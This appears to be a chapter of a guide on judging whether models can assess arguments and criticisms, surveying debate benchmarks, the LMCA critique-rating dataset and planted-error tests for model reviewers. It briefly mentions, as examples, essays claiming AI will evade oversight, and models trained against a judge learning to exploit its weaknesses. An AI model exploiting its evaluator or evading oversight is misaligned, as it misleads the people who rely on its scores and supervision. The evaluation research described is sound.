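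Tiwari, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *DebateBench*, used much longer material. Their 32 competitive debates each had eight speeches by four teams and averaged about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the official judging manual and asked them to predict the judges' decisions. The models' team rankings were wrong by about one place per team on average, which is a weak result because a random order would be wrong by 1.25. Their predicted speaker scores were within five points of the real ones about 70% of the time, but the real scores vary so little that guessing the average every time would succeed about 94% of the time, if the scores follow a bell curve.

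Models do better at rating single speeches. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with human raters on 631 speeches, each rated by 15 people. The strongest models ranked the speeches much as people did, though they gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches from older systems. They also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. But the task was to judge whether each text was a good opening speech, which has no opponent to answer, so a model could match people perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a reply answers an objection.

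Asking several models for a verdict may not help much either. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that leading models often agreed strongly when judging debates, partly because some came from the same family. But their consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

### Winning a debate is a different achievement

A debate judge compares the two sides' overall performances, while a reviewer checks whether a reply meets a particular objection. The judge in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) scores seven qualities, including rebuttal, clarity, conciseness and persuasiveness. Because rebuttal is only one of the seven, the result of a debate doesn't show whether a debater answered the most important objection.

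Debaters also have reasons not to concede, even when conceding would be the most useful reply. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used AI debaters that were instructed that winning was the primary objective and that they could not concede. Those rules make sense in a contest, but an author checking an essay may need to hear that the critic is right.

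Thorough replies can also win debates. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes a system that won 17 of 20 simulated debates against human-written material, with Google's Gemini as the judge. Gemini often praised the quality and density of the system's evidence and its line-by-line refutations. But a reply can address every line of an objection and still miss the point the objection depends on.

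A critic's change of mind is imperfect evidence that a reply worked. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, studied a large machine-learning conference where reviewers can revise their scores after reading the authors' replies. In 2025, 23% of the scores rose and 1% fell. Scores were more likely to rise after replies with specific evidence than after vague defences, but the best predictors of a change were the reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers made many of the changes within an hour of seeing one another's reviews, too soon for most authors to have written a careful reply.

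### Evasive answers and replies to reviewers

Researchers have directly labelled whether answers in political interviews respond to the question. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which systems classified answers by four US presidents as clear replies, clear non-replies or ambivalent. Systems could also choose among nine finer labels, such as "dodging", "deflection" and "partial". *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues), which introduced the original dataset, uses "equivocation" to mean evasive answering, not a word changing its meaning partway through an argument.

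The best system had an F1 score of 0.89 on the three broad categories, averaged so that each category counted equally. On the nine finer labels, the best score was 0.68 and the next best was 0.61. People also found the finer labels harder. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement between annotators of 0.64 on the broad categories and 0.48 on the finer ones. Clear replies and outright refusals were easy to tell apart, but answers in between were harder to classify. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) found that its system, like the annotators, confused ambivalent answers with clear ones.

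Two methods from the competition are useful for essays. The organisers split multi-part questions and judged the answer to each part separately, which would also have helped with Russell's mixed reply to Zador. The winning system identified the type of evasion first, then used that to determine the broad category. A reviewer can likewise have a model choose among the four failures before giving an overall verdict, as long as "the reply answers the objection" is also an option.

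The scores apply less well to arguments, because an interviewer usually wants information, which an answer either supplies or doesn't, while a critic wants a reason. If a critic asks why a machine would want to survive, an annotator could fairly call "because every intelligent machine wants to survive" a clear reply, even though it restates the disputed claim. Also, none of the nine labels is specifically for answers that reject a premise of the question, as LeCun's remark about brakes did.

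Peer review is closer to philosophical argument, because reviewers criticise claims and authors defend them. The simplest test is to match each criticism with the passage that addresses it. In *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please* (2024), de Wynter and Yuan tested GPT-4 on a dataset of 4,764 pairs of reviews and replies. Its F1 score for matching was about 54 out of 100, against 40 for the best earlier system. But when they asked for the same matches as a table of ones and zeros, the score fell below 10, which is worse than guessing. Asking a model to quote the matching passage is therefore safer than asking it to encode the match as numbers, at least with older models.

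*ActReview* (2026) uses a stricter instruction. For each criticism, a model must find the shortest passage that gives a substantive answer, or write "No Response". This works well for essays because the reader can see how little of the text answers each criticism. It cannot show whether the answer succeeds, since a passage can address the right point and still assume what the critic denies.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes Rebuttal Bench, which uses published exchanges between reviewers and authors to test whether a model can judge if an author's reply resolves the weakness a reviewer raised. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 out of 100 on one version and 65.9 on a harder one. Each version has only ten tasks, which an AI agent built and repeatedly revised to make them difficult. The scores show that a strong recent model can still misjudge a reply, but they don't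 estimate how often it would misjudge an ordinary one.

In the same study, the agent drafted a test that included a case where a reviewer had asked for a comparison with two particular systems and the authors supplied a table without them. A note in the draft pointed out the omission. An AI judge criticized the note for making the task trivial, because the test was meant to catch models that read replies too charitably. Without the note, a model would have to compare the table with the request to see that the authors had not met it. Objections to philosophical arguments rarely ask for anything so concrete, so someone must first work out what would count as an answer.

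### When the author also writes the objection

In a public exchange, a critic can respond that the reply missed the point, as Zador did. An essay's author chooses the objections, phrases them and answers them, with no critic there to respond. The author can therefore make an objection weak enough to answer, often without meaning to, because it is hard to state an objection well when you don't share it.

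An essay may completely answer the objection it states when informed critics would have raised a stronger one. A reviewer who takes the objection from the essay cannot catch this by checking whether the reply answers it. LeCun and Zador's article answers people who confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. One of the first commenters, Elliot Olds, pointed out that the people most worried about AI expect it to seek power as a means to other goals, and that he had never seen LeCun address this.

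LeCun wrote in the thread that "there will be mistakes, no doubt", and argued that people would correct them. An essay opposing him would also fail to answer his argument if it said that sceptics trust engineers never to make mistakes, and then refuted that claim with the story of Facebook's objectives. It would need to show why some mistakes might be impossible to correct in time.

Counting the places where an author discusses objections doesn't show whether the replies answer them. *Argument Collapse* (2026), a study of essays written by language models, labels paragraphs by their role. Its examples of a rebuttal include a paragraph that shows why critics' worry "doesn't survive scrutiny". The label helps describe an essay's structure, but an essay full of rebuttals may have answered only easy objections.

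A reviewer should therefore get the objection from outside the essay, preferably in the words of someone who holds it. If no published version is available, the reviewer can give a model the author's main argument, without the author's statement of the objection or the reply, and ask for the strongest objection to a named premise. Comparing the outside version with the author's shows whether the author has left out something important.

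The model can then take the critic's place. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a system for finding unstated limitations in scientific papers, has one copy of a model raise a concern and another answer it from the paper. The first copy must then concede if the answer addresses the concern, or otherwise narrow the concern to what remains unanswered. For an essay, the narrowed concern is more useful than a verdict of "unresponsive", because the author can see what the next draft has to answer. The reader should still check that the narrowed concern is part of the original objection, since a model that keeps raising new objections would never have to concede.

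## Judging whether a criticism of an argument succeeds

An editor who receives a hostile letter about an essay, or an author who gets a dozen complaints from a model reviewer, must decide which criticisms damage the argument before anyone drafts a reply. The task is recognition, because someone else has already pointed to the alleged fault. The closest evidence on how well models do this comes from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of position texts and critiques that experts rated by hand. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes how the dataset was built and how well the models of that year matched the experts.

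### Why the experts rated arguments

LMCA tests conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions that have no accessible ground truth and no agreed method, so people make progress on them by weighing arguments. One such question is whether people have free will, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer, which experiments can settle. Grading a model's conclusions would require an answer key, and nobody has one for free will or for whether advanced AI will escape human control.

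Cooper and colleagues address this problem by rating arguments. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that it conflicts with our intuitions about particular cases, or that it doesn't work when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central, that the second is harder to dispute, and that the second hardly matters if Alice has said she is discussing only finite cases. Because an objection can be strong against one text and useless against another, the raters always judge a critique together with the text it attacks.

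The raters' behaviour gives this approach some support. In one case they largely agreed on how strong a critique was, even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

The 2025 version contains 951 rated critiques of 442 position texts, which range from single sentences to essays of many pages. The texts come mainly from books, blogs, magazines and students' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. An expert took 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short text and critique.

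### The seven ratings

Each critique receives seven ratings from 0 to 1:

| Rating | What the expert asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the attacked claims were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | After some effort, can a reader pin down what the critique means? |
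| Dead weight | How much of the critique has no bearing on whether the position is right? |
| Single issue | Does the critique keep to one issue? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

A critique's centrality can sometimes be calculated. Suppose an essay gives a 50% chance that AI will seize power by itself and, independently, a 50% chance that a group of people will use AI to seize it, and concludes that there is a 75% chance of at least one of these happening. A critique that completely refutes the first claim lowers the total from 75% to 50%, a drop of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3.

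Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes. Cooper and colleagues use only this product when they score models, because experts often cannot clearly separate the two ratings. One position text in the dataset is an argument for approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. One of the reasons given is that voters can be honest without thinking strategically. A critic replies that someone who likes A and B almost equally and hates C still has to decide whether voting for B might make A lose. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The critique can be read as a complete refutation of a minor claim or a partial refutation of a bigger one. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall.

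The expert starts with the product as the overall rating, then adjusts it for insight, precision and mistakes. A critique that contains a perfect refutation but is rambling and full of errors might get only 0.5.

### Charges that earn little credit

A criticism that says only that a position doesn't justify its claims should get a strength score of zero. One that names a particular claim and calls it unjustified should score slightly higher, but still low unless the claim is obviously suspect. So "this essay begs the question" would, on its own, score close to zero even if it were true.

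This standard is mostly right for a reviewer too, because anyone can point out a premise that an author doesn't argue for. But the rubric also favours critiques that argue a claim is false, whereas a critic who alleges question-begging has to show that the support for a premise depends on the conclusion. A critique that shows this can still earn full marks, because it explains why the argument fails.

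Three other rules in the rubric help in judging criticisms of essays on AI risk. The first is that a criticism earns no credit for making a point the author must already have known. If an essay recommends licensing AI developers because it would prevent accidents, the criticism "licensing could have disadvantages" earns no credit, because everyone who favours a policy knows that policies can have disadvantages, so the critic has to name a specific one.

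Raters also have to read the position fairly literally. In the rubric's example, the position is that an AI's ability to remember everything makes it potentially very dangerous, and a critic describes an agent that remembers a great deal and is harmless. If the counterexample works, the critique is strong, because it refutes the claim that such a memory necessarily makes an agent dangerous. But its centrality is very low, because the position is only that the memory makes an AI potentially dangerous.

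When a text is ambiguous, the experts give most weight to the plausible reading that makes the critique weakest. A critic who accuses an author of equivocating on "tool" therefore has to show that the argument fails under either sense of the word, which the substitution test checks.

### Aunt Dahlia and the hidden "ought"

One short text in LMCA involves a charge very close to question-begging. Many philosophers hold that no set of purely factual premises can establish what anyone morally ought to do. The text claims to refute them with an argument about three characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

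1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and both premises look like statements of fact. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. The first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could accept it.

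Another critique targets the second premise. The argument reaches its conclusion only if "everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true" includes the claim that if she believes Bertie ought to do something, he ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so someone who denies all moral obligations and accepts the first premise must reject the second. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. It earned these ratings by showing exactly where the argument assumes the kind of claim it was supposed to derive, without trying to show that Aunt Dahlia is ever wrong.

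The second premise is like "every member of the committee went to Eton" in the earlier example about Fortesque. If the only way to establish the premise is to check each of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, nobody can know it before knowing whether Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

Claude Opus 4 rated the wrong critique, which was about the first premise, at 0.9. The model first wrote that this premise describes what somebody believes, but then concluded that the content of the belief still brought in an "ought", and praised the critique for pointing this out. Cooper and colleagues say this was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but a fairly typical kind of failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. Showing models worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

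A model could easily make the same mistake with an essay about AI. Suppose an author writes that many AI researchers believe AI could cause human extinction, and a critic complains that this assumes the danger it is meant to prove. The complaint is wrong, because a survey could confirm what the researchers believe even if the danger were imaginary. A better criticism would question the unstated premise that the researchers are likely to be right. The same complaint would be wrong for the same reason about an essay that reassures readers by reporting that most engineers consider their own systems safe. In both cases, it helps to ask the model whether someone who rejects the conclusion could accept the premise as written.

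### Two ways to score a model

Cooper and colleagues compare models with experts in two ways. The first, the weighted pairwise ranking error, checks whether the model puts two critiques of the same text in the right order. If an expert gives critique A a higher overall rating than critique B, the loss is:

- 0 if the model also rates A higher;
- the expert's rating of A minus the expert's rating of B, if the model rates B higher;
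- half that difference if the model rates them equally.

Averaging over the pairs for each text, and then over all the texts, gives the final figure. A lower figure is better.

Emery Cooper gave the two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia ratings of 0 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad one 0.9. If a model does that and gives the good one 0.85, its loss is 1 because it has the order wrong. If it gives both 0.9, its loss is 0.5. If it gives the good one 0.95, its loss is 0, even though it has called a worthless critique excellent. When the expert's ratings are 0.45 and 0.43, reversing their order gives a loss of only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert barely preferred one to the other.

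The second measure compares the ratings themselves. It is a weighted average of the absolute differences between the model and the expert:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term stands for the difference on that rating. If the expert gives a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, only clarity and the overall rating count, because the other ratings mean little for an unclear critique. On the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia, Claude Opus 4's ratings differed from Emery Cooper's by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

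This measure penalizes a model that rates critiques too generously, but it also rewards a lucky guess about how good critiques usually are. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ranked critiques no better than chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked them much better, yet Flash-Lite did slightly better on the second measure, at 0.358 against 0.375 (lower is better). The average overall rating in LMCA is a little over 0.3, so a model that can't tell good critiques from bad ones can do fairly well by rating them all low.

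### How models did in 2025

GPT-5 had the lowest ranking error in 2025, at 0.080. This was a little under half the error of random ratings, which scored 0.173. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090 and GPT-4o 0.146. Random ratings put about half the pairs in the wrong order, so a model that reversed every pair would score about 0.35. The measure gives more weight to pairs that the expert found easy to separate.

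The comparison with human experts uses the second measure, so its results cannot be compared with the 0.080. Three other experts had average losses of 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159 against Emery Cooper's first ratings. GPT-5's losses on the same critiques were between 0.204 and 0.211. GPT-5 was clearly worse than the experts, but close enough that Cooper and colleagues planned to add harder arguments.

They also gave four to six experts the same 52 critiques and had them discuss their ratings for seven to eight hours. The experts' initial ratings had losses of 0.081 to 0.127 against the average final rating, while GPT-5's loss was 0.169. Before the discussion, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings, which reduced her loss from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best model judges' verdicts while she did so, but most of the benefit seemed to come from the rechecking itself. Part of the improvement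 arises because her own final ratings count towards the average. Still, an editor who has time for only one extra check may gain more from rereading the critique than from asking a model about it.

Extended thinking made little difference in 2025. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's ranking error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Most of the other differences were also within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train extended thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it carries over poorly to philosophy.

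However, every model was told to think step by step, so the models without extended thinking also wrote out their reasons before giving a rating. This kind of reasoning does seem to help a strong model. In a small test reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (August 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it gave only a number and 0.050 when it reasoned first. It therefore makes sense to ask for the reasons before the verdict, which also gives the user something to check.

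### The larger dataset of August 2026

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 position texts and 1,461 critiques. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests, ACCoRD and DTBench. ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the other two for 20% each.

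Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, defines the new LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. This differs from both 2025 measures, and a higher score is now better. Because experts disagree with one another, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. If that judge also got full marks on the other two tests, its index score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

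Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score on August 10, 2026, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The index combines LMCA, which tests how well models judge critiques, with two other tests. Even with scores of 100 on the other two, Opus 5 would have needed at least about 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Cooper and colleagues say that the best LMCA scores were well below the ceiling.

The measures are easy to confuse, so here they are side by side:

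| Measure | Data | Better | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted pairwise ranking error | 2025 version, 856 pairs | Lower | GPT-5, 0.080 | Random ratings, 0.173 |
| Weighted loss over all ratings | 2025 version, 933 critiques | Lower | GPT-5, 0.211 | Other experts, 0.139 to 0.159 on smaller shared sets |
| LMCA score | 2026 version, 1,461 critiques | Higher | At least about 56 for Claude Opus 5, inferred from its index score | Estimated ceiling, 85 |
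| Conceptual Reasoning Index | 2026 version of LMCA plus two other tests | Higher | Claude Opus 5, 73.6 | Estimated ceiling, 91 |

Index scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, so models released after August have probably done better. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that the best models would start to reach the ceiling on LMCA in about August 2027.

Comparing a model before and after a change, on a single version of the data, avoids the problem of mixed measures. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LMCA this way in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They trained four open models to avoid gambling with resources and found that the models' conceptual reasoning stayed largely the same.

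The correlation also measures only whether a model's ratings rise and fall with the experts' ratings, so a model that rated every critique 0.3 too high could still score 100. A good LMCA score is therefore better evidence that a model can rank several critiques than that it is right to call a single critique "devastating".

### Fluent criticism with nothing in it

People who use models as reviewers will often ask one model to assess criticism that another has written. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined this with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. Among critiques in one held-out set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, Qwen gave 29% of the 58 model-written ones a rating of 0.9 or more, compared with 10% of the 42 human-written ones. Its average ratings were 0.72 and 0.62, far too high for both groups.

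One explanation is that the model mistakes fluent, confident writing for good criticism. Another is how Cooper and colleagues chose the model-written critiques. They had their best model judges rate a large number of generated critiques, then picked from those the judges disagreed on and those the judges rated highly, sometimes wrongly. The worthless critiques in LMCA are therefore more likely than usual to fool a model. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls this effect fairly weak, since nobody selected the critiques to fool Qwen 3.6-27B in particular, but it could still account for part of the gap. The groups are also small, and 29% and 10% are only about 17 and 4 critiques.

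The researchers then trained Qwen on a few hundred expert ratings. The model predicted a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing out its reasons, and its rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. After training, it rated none of the 100 worthless critiques 0.9 or higher.

A model could achieve this just by marking everything down, but that would leave its ranking error unchanged. The ranking error fell in all five of the researchers' splits of the data into training and test sets. Training closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. For one split, the researchers also trained the model for longer, and its error fell from 0.111 to 0.053.

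It is harder to tell what the model learned. Model-written critiques in LMCA tend to be weak, and the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a judge could do well by recognising who wrote a critique. To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the improvement remained. The model therefore did not simply memorise phrases, but rewording may preserve other clues, such as a critique's length or the kind of point it makes.

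The ratings barely changed when the researchers reworded the critiques, even before training. Rewriting a suspicious critique in plainer language is therefore unlikely to lower its score from a model that rates critiques too highly. Showing the model a few correctly rated critiques, including one that sounds authoritative but deserves a zero, may work better. Developers could also use a trained judge to train other models, but those models might learn to exploit its weaknesses.

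### Whose judgement counts as correct

A score on LMCA mostly measures agreement with one person. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version. The later version has 2,140 ratings, so more than half of its critiques have only one rating. Cooper is an experienced researcher, and the other experts' ratings were usually close to hers after discussion, but they all work on similar questions and may share assumptions.

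Most of the large disagreements between the raters were about what a text's main conclusion was, or how much credit a vague critique should get for heading towards a good point. In the 52-critique test, discussion narrowed all but three of the large disagreements to 0.3 or less.

One of those three is especially relevant to question-begging. The position is that the state should enforce an even ethnic mix in every district, moving households if necessary, because segregation keeps minority families poor. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live, which planners should not override even for the sake of equality. The four experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about how far the author had already taken this point into account. Someone who supports forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts choice and thinks equality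 matters more. If so, the critic assumes that choice matters more without giving that person a reason to change their mind, and so begs the question. An author who gets a complaint like this should check whether the critic has supported the disputed value or only asserted it.

Models do less well in a study that used ordinary people's judgements, although the two sets of results are hard to compare. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models on 13,952 comparisons between arguments on the same topic. Crowdworkers had already said which argument in each pair was better in its logic, in its power to persuade, or in how much it helped to resolve the disagreement. Ocampo and colleagues turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ and sets the probability that A beats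 B at:

P(A beats B) = γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B))

An argument twice as strong as its rival should win two comparisons out of three. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 with the crowdworkers. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the type of correlation.

These correlations are low compared with LMCA's estimated ceiling of 0.85, but the models in this study were older and only one crowdworker judged each pair, so agreement between crowdworkers is unknown. The task was also different, since an argument can be the better of two on its topic and still miss the point of the text it is supposed to answer. The models changed fewer than 7.75% of their answers over three runs, even though they often disagreed with the crowdworkers, so asking a model again to check its verdict may only reproduce the same mistake.

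Experts' standards for judging a model's philosophy may also change over time. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) reports on a three-year study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues asked 16 philosophy scholars to assess anonymised philosophical responses and interviewed them about AI. As the scholars came to recognise the formal competence of AI systems, they drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. The sample is small, and the scholars may just have learned what to look for. LMCA's raters do not see who wrote a critique, but Cooper and colleagues admit that they can often tell when a model did, so changing attitudes to AI could affect their ratings too.

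### Judging a complaint about an essay on AI risk

Only a small minority of the critiques in an early release of LMCA concerned AI safety or decision theory. The rest covered subjects such as ethics, politics and the philosophy of mind. Judging critiques takes similar skills in all these subjects, but a model's familiarity with arguments about AI risk could lead it to approve a well-known objection even when the essay never makes the claim being objected to.

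Cooper and colleagues also don't report separate scores for different kinds of fault, so a model could do well on LMCA by recognising false claims and irrelevant points but still be poor at telling a justified charge of question-begging from an unjustified one. The dataset contains such charges, for example in the critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia, but one text is not enough to establish how often models judge them correctly.

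LMCA gives the model a critique, so the model never has to find a fault on its own. Tests that plant faults in sound texts measure that skill more directly. As a partial solution, Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique of a text that already has three rated ones. A second model then rates the new critique, using the rubric and the three earlier critiques with their ratings. They say that these ratings are fairly accurate, but they don't yet include them in the index. Even this would show only that a model can write a strong critique, which it can do while missing the circular step on which the whole essay depends.

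A reader can use the same method on a single essay by first rating two or three complaints about it, then giving the model those ratings along with the new complaint. If the new complaint is that the essay begs the question and the model can't explain how the premise depends on the conclusion, the model's agreement with the critic is very weak evidence that the complaint is correct.

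## Testing a model reviewer for missed faults, false alarms and bias

The most direct way to learn how far to trust a model reviewer is to give it essays whose faults are already known. Nobody seems to have published such a test for question-begging in essays about AI risk. LMCA comes closest because its subjects, according to Anthropic, include risks from advanced AI, but it doesn't test detection. The evidence on detection is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from researchers who planted errors in scientific papers and counted how many a model found.

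### What planted errors have shown

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error that undermines one of its key claims. *ProReviewer* (2026) introduces a review system and tests it on 115 of the faulty papers that Dycke and Gurevych created for *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025).

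| Study | What counted as finding an error | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | A comment that matched the error | 71%, GPT-5.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A comment that quoted the altered text and explained the same error | 72%, GPT-5.5 inside a review system called OpenAIReview |
| *FLAWS* | The error was among the model's top ten candidates | 39%, GPT-5 |
| *ProReviewer* | A mention among the paper's weaknesses | 27%, ProReviewer, built on a small model |

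Differences in model strength probably explain part of the spread, but the number of comments also matters. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper, while *FLAWS* counted only ten candidates. A detection rate therefore means little unless we also know how many possible faults the reviewer reported.

Among these researchers, only Nguyen and colleagues list circular reasoning as one of their planted errors. In their example, a proof concludes that a function is one-to-one because it has an inverse, but justifies the inverse by assuming the function is one-to-one. Their best system caught about 70% of the reasoning errors, but that category also includes missing cases and faulty inductions, and the figure is based on few errors. They planted these errors only in proofs, which spell out more of their steps than persuasive essays do.

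Missing premises may be harder to find. When Litvak pooled the output of every system, seven of the 100 errors were still undetected, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. A hidden premise poses the same problem because every sentence on the page may look fine.

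Dycke and Gurevych added a control that the other studies lack. They broke the reasoning in some copies of 133 papers and made only harmless edits, such as switching between British and American spelling, to others. None of the review systems they tested was significantly more critical of the faulty copies than of the harmlessly edited ones. The models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, and a review can mention a fault without becoming more negative overall. But harmless edits also changed the reviews a lot. Only 27% to 57% of the points made about the original or the edited copy appeared in both reviews, depending on the system. A reviewer that objects to a faulty copy but not to the original may therefore be reacting to the edit rather than the fault.

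### A test for essays on AI risk

Someone could adapt these methods to essays as follows:

1. Collect ten unpublished essays, half arguing that AI is dangerous and half arguing that it is not. Record each essay's conclusion and intended audience.
2. Ask experts on both sides to list the inferences in each essay, and revise it until they agree that no step begs the question against that audience.
3. Make ten faulty copies of each essay, with one planted fault in each. For every faulty copy, make a sound copy with a harmless edit of similar length in the same place.
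4. Give the copies to other experts who don't know which ones contain faults.
5. Give each copy to the model in a new conversation, with an open request to report any serious problems in the reasoning.
6. Credit the model only if it identifies the right place and gives the right explanation. Have experts check everything else it reports.

The experts in the second step don't have to believe the essays, because requiring essays that everyone finds convincing would leave none for the test. Someone who expects AI to go well can still agree that a pessimistic essay offers independent support for each premise, even if that support seems weak.

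With 100 faults, there can be 25 of each type:

| Fault | How to plant it |
|---|---|
| Open question-begging | Replace the evidence for a premise with a reworded version of the conclusion |
| Hidden premise | Delete a disputed premise and its support, but keep the step that needs them |
| Equivocation | Rewrite one step so that it is true only in a different sense of a key term |
| Unresponsive reply | Replace the answer to an objection with one that assumes the disputed claim |

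The faults should also vary in depth, meaning how much of the essay a reader has to connect to see them. Suppose an essay argues that people will lose control of AI because AI systems will evade oversight. At the shallowest depth, the next sentence supports the claim about evasion by saying that people will be unable to control such systems. At a middle depth, that sentence is in another section. At the greatest depth, the essay supports the claim about evasion by saying that safety tests will fail. Pages later, it supports the claim about tests by saying that people will have lost control, and each passage looks reasonable on its own.

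It is worth trying the faults on a model before the full test, in case they are too easy. Litvak's first batch was so basic that models caught nearly everything, and harder errors required deletions as well as insertions. People should also write at least some of the faults. Nguyen and colleagues used a model to write theirs, and warn that it may have tended to produce mistakes that other models easily notice.

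Blind experts are needed because a planted fault may not be a real fault. A member of Nguyen's team checked 40 planted errors and found that 33 were clearly errors, 5 were ambiguous and 2 were not errors. Dycke and Gurevych's annotators judged that about 90% of the edits made a paper unsound, but their agreement on this was only 0.20 after correcting for chance. If the blind experts miss a fault but accept it when shown it, it should stay in the test as a hard item, but if they still reject it, it should be removed.

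The experts shouldn't know how well the model usually does either. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of long solutions in which experts marked the errors, describes a clinician who agreed with a model less often after learning that it was usually wrong. That is only one person, but hiding the model's record from the experts has no downside.

Recchia and colleagues also report that flaws are harder to find when a solution reaches the right conclusion. Some of the essays should therefore argue for claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as that AI systems will sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend. A model that finds circular arguments only when they support surprising conclusions would miss the faults in these essays.

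### Asking openly and giving credit strictly

The tester might start with an open request: "Review the reasoning in this essay. Quote any passage with a serious problem and explain the problem. If there are none, say so." Only the answer to this request measures detection. In separate conversations, the tester can then ask whether the essay begs the question anywhere and whether a particular complaint about it is correct. The last question is a fair test because the complaint is correct for only the faulty copy in each pair.

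The model should list every problem before it writes a summary. *ProReviewer* found that some errors appeared in its system's working notes but not in the final review. Someone who read only the final review would wrongly count these errors as undetected.

Recchia and colleagues distinguish seeing that a solution is flawed from saying where the flaw is. In the essay about oversight, the complaint "the author is overconfident about evasion" is in the right place but doesn't identify the fault. To earn credit, the model has to say that the essay's only support for evasion is the loss of control that evasion was meant to prove. Nguyen and colleagues automated a similar rule. A comment counted only if it quoted the altered passage and another model rated its explanation at least 3 out of 5 for matching the planted error.

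That rule needs two changes for essays. The fault in a circular argument involves at least two statements, so the model should get credit for quoting any one of them if it explains how they connect. A deleted premise can't be quoted, so the model should instead point to the inference that needs it.

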